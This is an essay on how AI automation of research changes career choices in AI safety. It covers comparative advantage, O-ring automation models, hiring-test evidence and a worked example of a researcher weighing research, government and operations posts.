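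Anthropic instead measures how much of its research and development its own AI, Claude, carries out. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Claude was partly rating its own work.

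An outside assessment supports this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 employee interviews, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

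A comparable figure for safety research is hard to find. Much of that research consists of well-defined experiments, and agents probably do about as well on these as they do elsewhere. They may do worse when it is hard to tell whether an answer is right, such as when a team decides which dangers to study. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also be a safety researcher, but accepts that safety may not keep pace with the rest of AI research.

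### When automation makes the remaining work more valuable

Ana's experiments and briefings simply add up. In Kremer's O-ring model the qualities of different tasks multiply, and Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to the tasks within one person's job. The worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. If she divides her time evenly, output is

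(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ.

If a machine does *k* of the tasks with quality θ, she can spend all her time on the others, and output becomes

θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a researcher splits 40 hours equally between choosing a question, running experiments, analysing the results and explaining them. Output is the product of the quality of the four tasks, and quality is proportional to the hours spent. Ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1, so her output is 1. If a machine runs the experiments and analyses the results with a quality of 1, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two tasks, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Choosing a question that is 10% better now adds 0.4 to output instead of 0.1. Output still rises if the machine is worse than she was, as long as its quality on each task is above 0.5.

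Gans and Goldfarb conclude that employers may adopt several automation tools at once even when the technology improves smoothly. For example, if automating each task costs 1.4 units, automating one isn't worthwhile because output rises by only 1.37. Automating two is worthwhile because output rises by 3 and the cost is 2.8.

If the machine's work has a quality above 1, and the machine costs nothing and can do any of the tasks, the researcher should do only one task and leave the rest to the machine. Spending the whole week on that task gives it a quality of 4.

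| Machine's quality | Output with the researcher | Output without her | She adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 171.5 | 150.1 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

Her contribution grows ninefold and then disappears. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, reaches a similar conclusion for whole economies: automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, but automating all of them lowers it. A commenter on aleximas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gave another reason to expect the final drop to be sudden. An employer saves a whole salary only by automating the last task, so it may wait until the rest of the job is easy to automate and then automate the whole job at once.

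Rising productivity doesn't protect jobs if nobody wants more of the product. In an example from aleximas, ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers buy no more than before, nine workers lose their jobs. Safety research has plenty of unanswered questions, so demand for it should grow as it gets cheaper. Demand for policy briefings is more limited, since a legislator who needs one briefing on a bill has little use for ten.

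Handing work back and forth also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparative advantage can therefore be the wrong guide to who should do a step when AI carries out several neighbouring steps in a row. If a person would save an hour on the middle step of three, but passing the work to her and back takes two hours, the AI should do all three.

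### Why juniors may not benefit

The researcher in the example gained because the freed hours were her own. Many teams divide the work differently, with a senior person choosing the questions and a junior running the experiments. If AI runs the experiments, the junior has time to spare, but she may not yet be good at choosing questions. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that automation can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task.

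The employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors within two to five years, and more people skilled in research judgement, strategy, dealing with people and directing AI systems. MATS Research also reports that some teams had already found that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did. Seniors noticed when the AI's code was poorly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built on it until somebody had to rewrite it.

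The forecast about juniors looks sound, and two to five years may be too long, given how much agents improved between March and October. The forecast about judgement is less secure. In the autumn, OpenAI researchers still complained about their agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that they also ask AI what to investigate.

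Juniors may also need the routine work to learn. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, Fradkin mentions Phil Trammell's point that people learn from doing every part of a job, so handing over some of it can make them worse at the rest. A safety organisation that stops hiring juniors spends less time on supervision now, but it may find fewer people with good judgement in five years. The shortage will matter less if AI has good judgement by then.

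### Research, management, operations or policy?

For someone choosing research, these changes favour learning to pick questions and check results over learning to run experiments faster. Checking could become a large job. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts, withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. But AI can also do much of the checking. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them.

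Management may become part of the researcher's own job. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of the day. Directing agents involves setting goals and judging results, much like managing researchers, but not resolving conflicts or helping people plan their careers. If organisations hire fewer juniors, they will also need fewer people to manage them. The current shortage of supervisors is therefore a better reason to take a supervising job now than to spend several years training for one.

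The argument that a head of operations makes other people's work possible also gets weaker if AI can do that work. In the earlier calculation, she added 4 units in a year because five researchers could then join. An institute that could get the same research from AI agents wouldn't need to fill those five posts. OpenAI reported a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

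Some support work is already disappearing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its office hours. By aleximas's reasoning, jobs with few tasks are most at risk, because automating one or two tasks removes the whole job. For example, a payroll clerk is more exposed than a chief of staff, who hires, plans, negotiates and deals with whatever else comes up.

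Policy analysis may be as exposed to AI as research is, since much of it is reading and writing. These already account for over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT in the study by Liao and colleagues. An AI system can summarise a bill or compare regulations, but officials may still want to question a person they know and can hold responsible. That would protect people who negotiate and advise in person more than those who write reports, but only a limited number of them, because officials have limited time for meetings.

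AI changes which job is best only if it takes over some kinds of work faster than others. Suppose someone would do 10 units of good this year in research or 6 in policy, and AI halves the value of her research each year but reduces the value of her policy work by only a tenth. Over three years she would do more good in research (17.5 units, compared with 16.3 in policy), but over four years she would do more in policy (20.6 units, compared with 18.8 in research). If AI halved the value of both each year, research would be the better choice however long she planned to work.

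She could also do research for one year and then move to policy work, for a total of 24.6 units over the four years. But policy work depends on contacts and knowledge of government, which she would start building a year later. Moving after a year is still better than starting in policy now, unless the late start makes her more than about 27% less useful there in the remaining three years.

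## How can a person estimate their own comparative advantage?

The examples so far came with figures, but someone choosing a real job has to estimate them. Benjamin Todd and Matt had to do this when they decided which of them would run 80,000 Hours and which would earn to give, and theirs was about the easiest case possible.

In a 2017 talk, Todd said that if he and Matt had both earned to give, 80,000 Hours would never have existed. If both had worked there, it would have struggled to raise money early on and grown more slowly. Matt instead became one of its largest early donors, and his donations also helped to start several other charities. These alternatives show that the two men should have taken different jobs, but not who should have taken which. To decide that, they also had to consider the reverse arrangement, with Matt as chief executive and Todd as donor, so they compared themselves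 side by side for both roles.

They knew each other and were considering the same two roles. No employer had to choose between them, and each could see whether the other did what he had agreed to do. Even so, they had to guess who would be the better chief executive, and nobody will know how well Matt would have done.

### A procedure for harder cases

Most people don't know who else is applying. They can still start with what they know best, their own abilities, and add information about other people as they get it:

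1. Rank the kinds of work by single-player advantage. This takes no knowledge of other people's options, and the first on the list will often be the person's comparative advantage too.
2. List real posts. Nobody can name the next-best candidate for "operations", but the director of an institute may know who else could run operations there.
3. For each post, estimate how much good the next-best candidate would do and subtract it, because the employer would get that much anyway. A talent survey can provide a first guess until an employer gives a better one.
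4. Add the good that candidate would do elsewhere, multiplied by the chance that they would really do it. This will be close to zero if the candidate would leave the field.
5. Consider how long the need will last. A shortage that ends in a year is a poor reason for a move that takes three years to reverse.
6. Find the estimate that could change the ranking, and test that one first.

### What to ask employers

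For the third and fourth steps, 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how much good the applicant would do in the role, how much good the other candidates would do in it, and what those candidates would do if they weren't hired. She can put a number on the first answer by asking what yearly donation the employer would value as highly as her work.

Employers with plenty of money tend to name very large sums, so she should ask the same question about the next-best candidate. If the answers are $300,000 for her and $200,000 for the other candidate, the other candidate would do about two-thirds as much as she would. That ratio can be roughly right even if both sums are far too high.

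An employer who has just made a candidate an offer has a reason to exaggerate her lead over the second choice. She can ask factual questions, which are harder to answer wrongly, such as how long the post has been open and whether the employer would hire someone else or restart the search if she declined. Sometimes the employer might hire nobody. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, the median value of the second choice for a junior post was $95,000, which may be little more than the cost of hiring somebody.

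She should also tell the employer about her other options, so that it can consider the good she would do elsewhere, as *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* advises.

A large number of applicants doesn't prove that the best one is easy to replace, so a person who has no offer yet can't judge the competition by that number alone. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used simulated hiring rounds. If ability varies the way height does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply, and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ). If ability varies more like income, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the gap can grow, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody exceptional.

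80,000 Hours didn't know whether output in most jobs varies like income, where a few people are far above the rest, or like height, where most people are close to the average. It suspected that research is more like income, but had seen evidence that even doctors' output varies more like height. The true gap between applicants is also smaller than it appears, because some of the apparent gap comes from errors in judging them.

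If ability varies like income, then when an organisation hires ten people at once, the gap in ability between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only about a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. So somebody who only just gets into a fellowship adds little over the person who just misses out. But if the best of the ten declines, the eleventh gets the place, and the gap between those two is large. A successful applicant should therefore ask roughly where she ranked.

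### A researcher with three options

Ruth, a hypothetical AI safety researcher, could join a research team, work for a government institute or become head of operations at a growing nonprofit. She writes each estimate as a range, in units of good per year.

| Post | Ruth | Next-best candidate | That candidate's work elsewhere | Ruth adds (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 9 to 11 | 8 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 3.5 |
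| Government | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 2.5 |
| Head of operations | 2 to 12 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 5 |

The next-best researcher would do 5 units of good in another safety job, and Ruth thinks he has a 20% to 60% chance of finding one, so his expected contribution is 1 to 3 units. The other two candidates would probably leave AI safety. Ruth's estimate of her own value in operations spans a wide range because she has never managed a team. According to 80,000 Hours, a great operator can multiply the output of a whole team, but Ruth might also be worse than the next-best candidate.

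Her single-player advantage is in research, where she would do about 10 units of good, compared with 7 in operations and 6 in government. After she subtracts what the next-best candidates would do, operations comes first with 4.5, followed by government with 2 and research with 1.5. Adding the good those candidates would do elsewhere moves research up to second, behind operations.

Ruth then tries both ends of each range, keeping the other estimates at their midpoints. Varying eight of the nine estimates never changes which post is best, and she never adds more than 4.5 units in research or 3.5 in government. The exception is how much good she would do as head of operations. She could add anything from 0 to 10 units there, and research becomes the better choice if she would do less than 5.5 units of good. Two smaller errors together could also change the answer. If she would do 11 units of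 good in research and the next-best researcher has a 60% chance of another safety job, she would add 5.5 units in research, slightly more than in operations.

She also has to consider how long the shortage will last. Suppose good operations managers become easier to find, and the nonprofit could hire somebody who would do 6 units. From then on, Ruth would add only 1.5 units a year. Over four years, operations would be better than research only if the shortage lasted more than about two years and three months. But if she could return to research as soon as the shortage ended, without losing any skill, operations would be the better choice however short the shortage was.

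### Comparing oneself with the wrong people

Ruth could easily get these figures wrong by comparing herself with her friends. If they all run large conferences, she may decide that she is bad at organising, but the relevant comparison is with the person the nonprofit would otherwise hire.

Comparing herself with the general public would mislead her in the other direction. She may be better at programming than nearly everyone in the country, but so are the other applicants for the research post. 80,000 Hours often sees people reason that they should do research because they are analytical, even though the community already has many analytical people.

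A person can rank much lower in a narrower group. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* gives the example of a subject in which about half of graduate students go into academia. If the stronger students are the ones who stay, a student in the top quarter of the class might then be in the top half of academics. The guide recommends comparing people with similar experience and, if possible, looking at how fast they improve rather than how good they are now.

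The general public is a more useful comparison for someone choosing a skill that takes years to learn, because she will compete with people who haven't joined the field yet. 80,000 Hours expects a community to become more like the general population as it grows. A commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* suggested graduates of top universities as another possible guide to future members. These graduates seem closer to the people who will apply for most AI safety jobs.

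### The 80,000 Hours formula

In its 2018 article on comparative advantage, 80,000 Hours combined several of these considerations in a formula that it called very rough:

long-term impact = (career capital potential + role impact potential) × (personal fit + relative fit).

Career capital means the skills, connections and reputation that help a person do more good later. Multiplying by fit makes sense because someone who is twice as productive will do roughly twice as much good and probably build a better reputation.

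Adding career capital to role impact is harder to justify, because unless the two share a unit, the result can depend on the scales chosen. Suppose one job scores 8 out of 10 for impact and 2 for career capital, and another scores 3 and 6. The first job ranks higher, with a total of 10 against 9. If we score career capital out of 20 instead, the second ranks higher, with 15 against 12. Career capital is also worth less to someone who expects AI to take over most of her work within a few years, because she would have less time to use it.

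Adding the two kinds of fit gives them equal weight. But 80,000 Hours keeps personal fit in the formula partly because other people may not respond to one person's choice, so the weight of personal fit should depend on how much others respond.

Changing the weights doesn't always help, though. In the first example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, Ana's comparative advantage was in operations. If we leave out career capital and use the value of a typical hire as the role's impact, the formula gives her these scores:

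| Post | Role impact | Personal fit | Relative fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 18.7 |
| Policy | 4 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 12.3 |
| Operations | 5 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 12.8 |

Research ranks first however we weight the two kinds of fit. Ana belonged in operations mainly because Ben was so good at research, but relative fit doesn't show this because it averages Ben with Chloe. The formula is a useful list of things to consider, but Ruth would learn more by asking about the next-best candidate for each post.

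### Should personal fit decide?

Some advisers would tell Ruth to skip most of this. *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) recommends choosing between AI safety jobs mainly by personal fit, meaning what someone is really good at and really enjoys. Ngo thinks the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of these jobs. If people can't tell which of several promising options is best, 80,000 Hours likewise advises them to pick the one that suits them best. It cites a study of leaders in various fields, in which the top 10% made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%.

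Comparative advantage is also harder to estimate, because it depends on how good everyone else would be at each job. Shortages also change, and one commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* recalled that the community had wanted web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff. Another recommended that people focus on personal fit, comparing themselves with everyone in the world. But someone had pointed out in an earlier comment that if personal fit is all that matters, advisers have no reason to recommend particular kinds of work.

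Ngo's advice is good for somebody who would be excellent at one job and mediocre at the others, but it doesn't help someone who would be about equally good at two. That person doesn't need to know everyone's abilities to choose better than she would on personal fit alone, because a single conversation may reveal that one employer has a strong second choice and the other has nobody else.

Ruth's case supports both sides. Whether she should move to operations depends on how good she would be at it, as Ngo would expect, but how good she has to be depends on the other candidates. If the next-best head of operations would do 5 units of good instead of 2.5, Ruth would have to do at least 8 units, instead of 5.5, to justify leaving research.

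### Which tests give the most information?

80,000 Hours recommends starting with the quickest tests and reconsidering the options after each one. Someone might read about a job for two to five hours, talk for two hours with a person who does it, and then spend about 20 hours on three more conversations and a book or two. The next tests are projects or applications that take one to four weeks. She should consider an internship, a degree or another commitment of two months to two years only after these shorter tests. She can stop testing once her best guess is no longer changing.

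Evidence from employers suggests which tests predict performance. The guide reports a 2022 reanalysis of hundreds of studies of hiring methods, in which a correlation of 0 means a method does not predict performance and 1 means it predicts it perfectly.

| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.33 |
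| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

Even the best method of predicting job performance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in it. 80,000 Hours recommends that candidates ask people who hire for a job which traits matter most and how their own compare, and that they try work as close as possible to the job itself. It also recommends averaging at least five people's predictions instead of relying on one.

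Applications can combine several of these tests. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem. An applicant tries the work and receives a decision from someone who supervises such work.

A rejection is weak evidence that someone would be bad at the work. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS data on a website that isn't MATS's own, compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows analyzed in each. Another analysis on the same site found that a coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them. Mentors rated only people who got in, so the applications and the coding test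 might be more predictive among all applicants. Even so, the results of several applications are much more informative than the result of one.

Ruth already knows a lot about her research ability, so another research project would be a poor use of her time. Even if it showed that she would do 11 units of good in research, she would still add only 4.5, less than the 5 she expects to add in operations. She should test her ability in operations instead, perhaps by covering for an operations manager on leave.

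Suppose the value of her work in operations is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 12. If she learned the true value before choosing, she would take the research post whenever that value was below 5.5, and she would expect to add about 5.6 units a year instead of 5. Over three years, that is a gain of about 1.8 units. She would lose about 0.4 units if a four-week trial delayed her start, so the trial would be worthwhile even if it gave her only a quarter of that gain.
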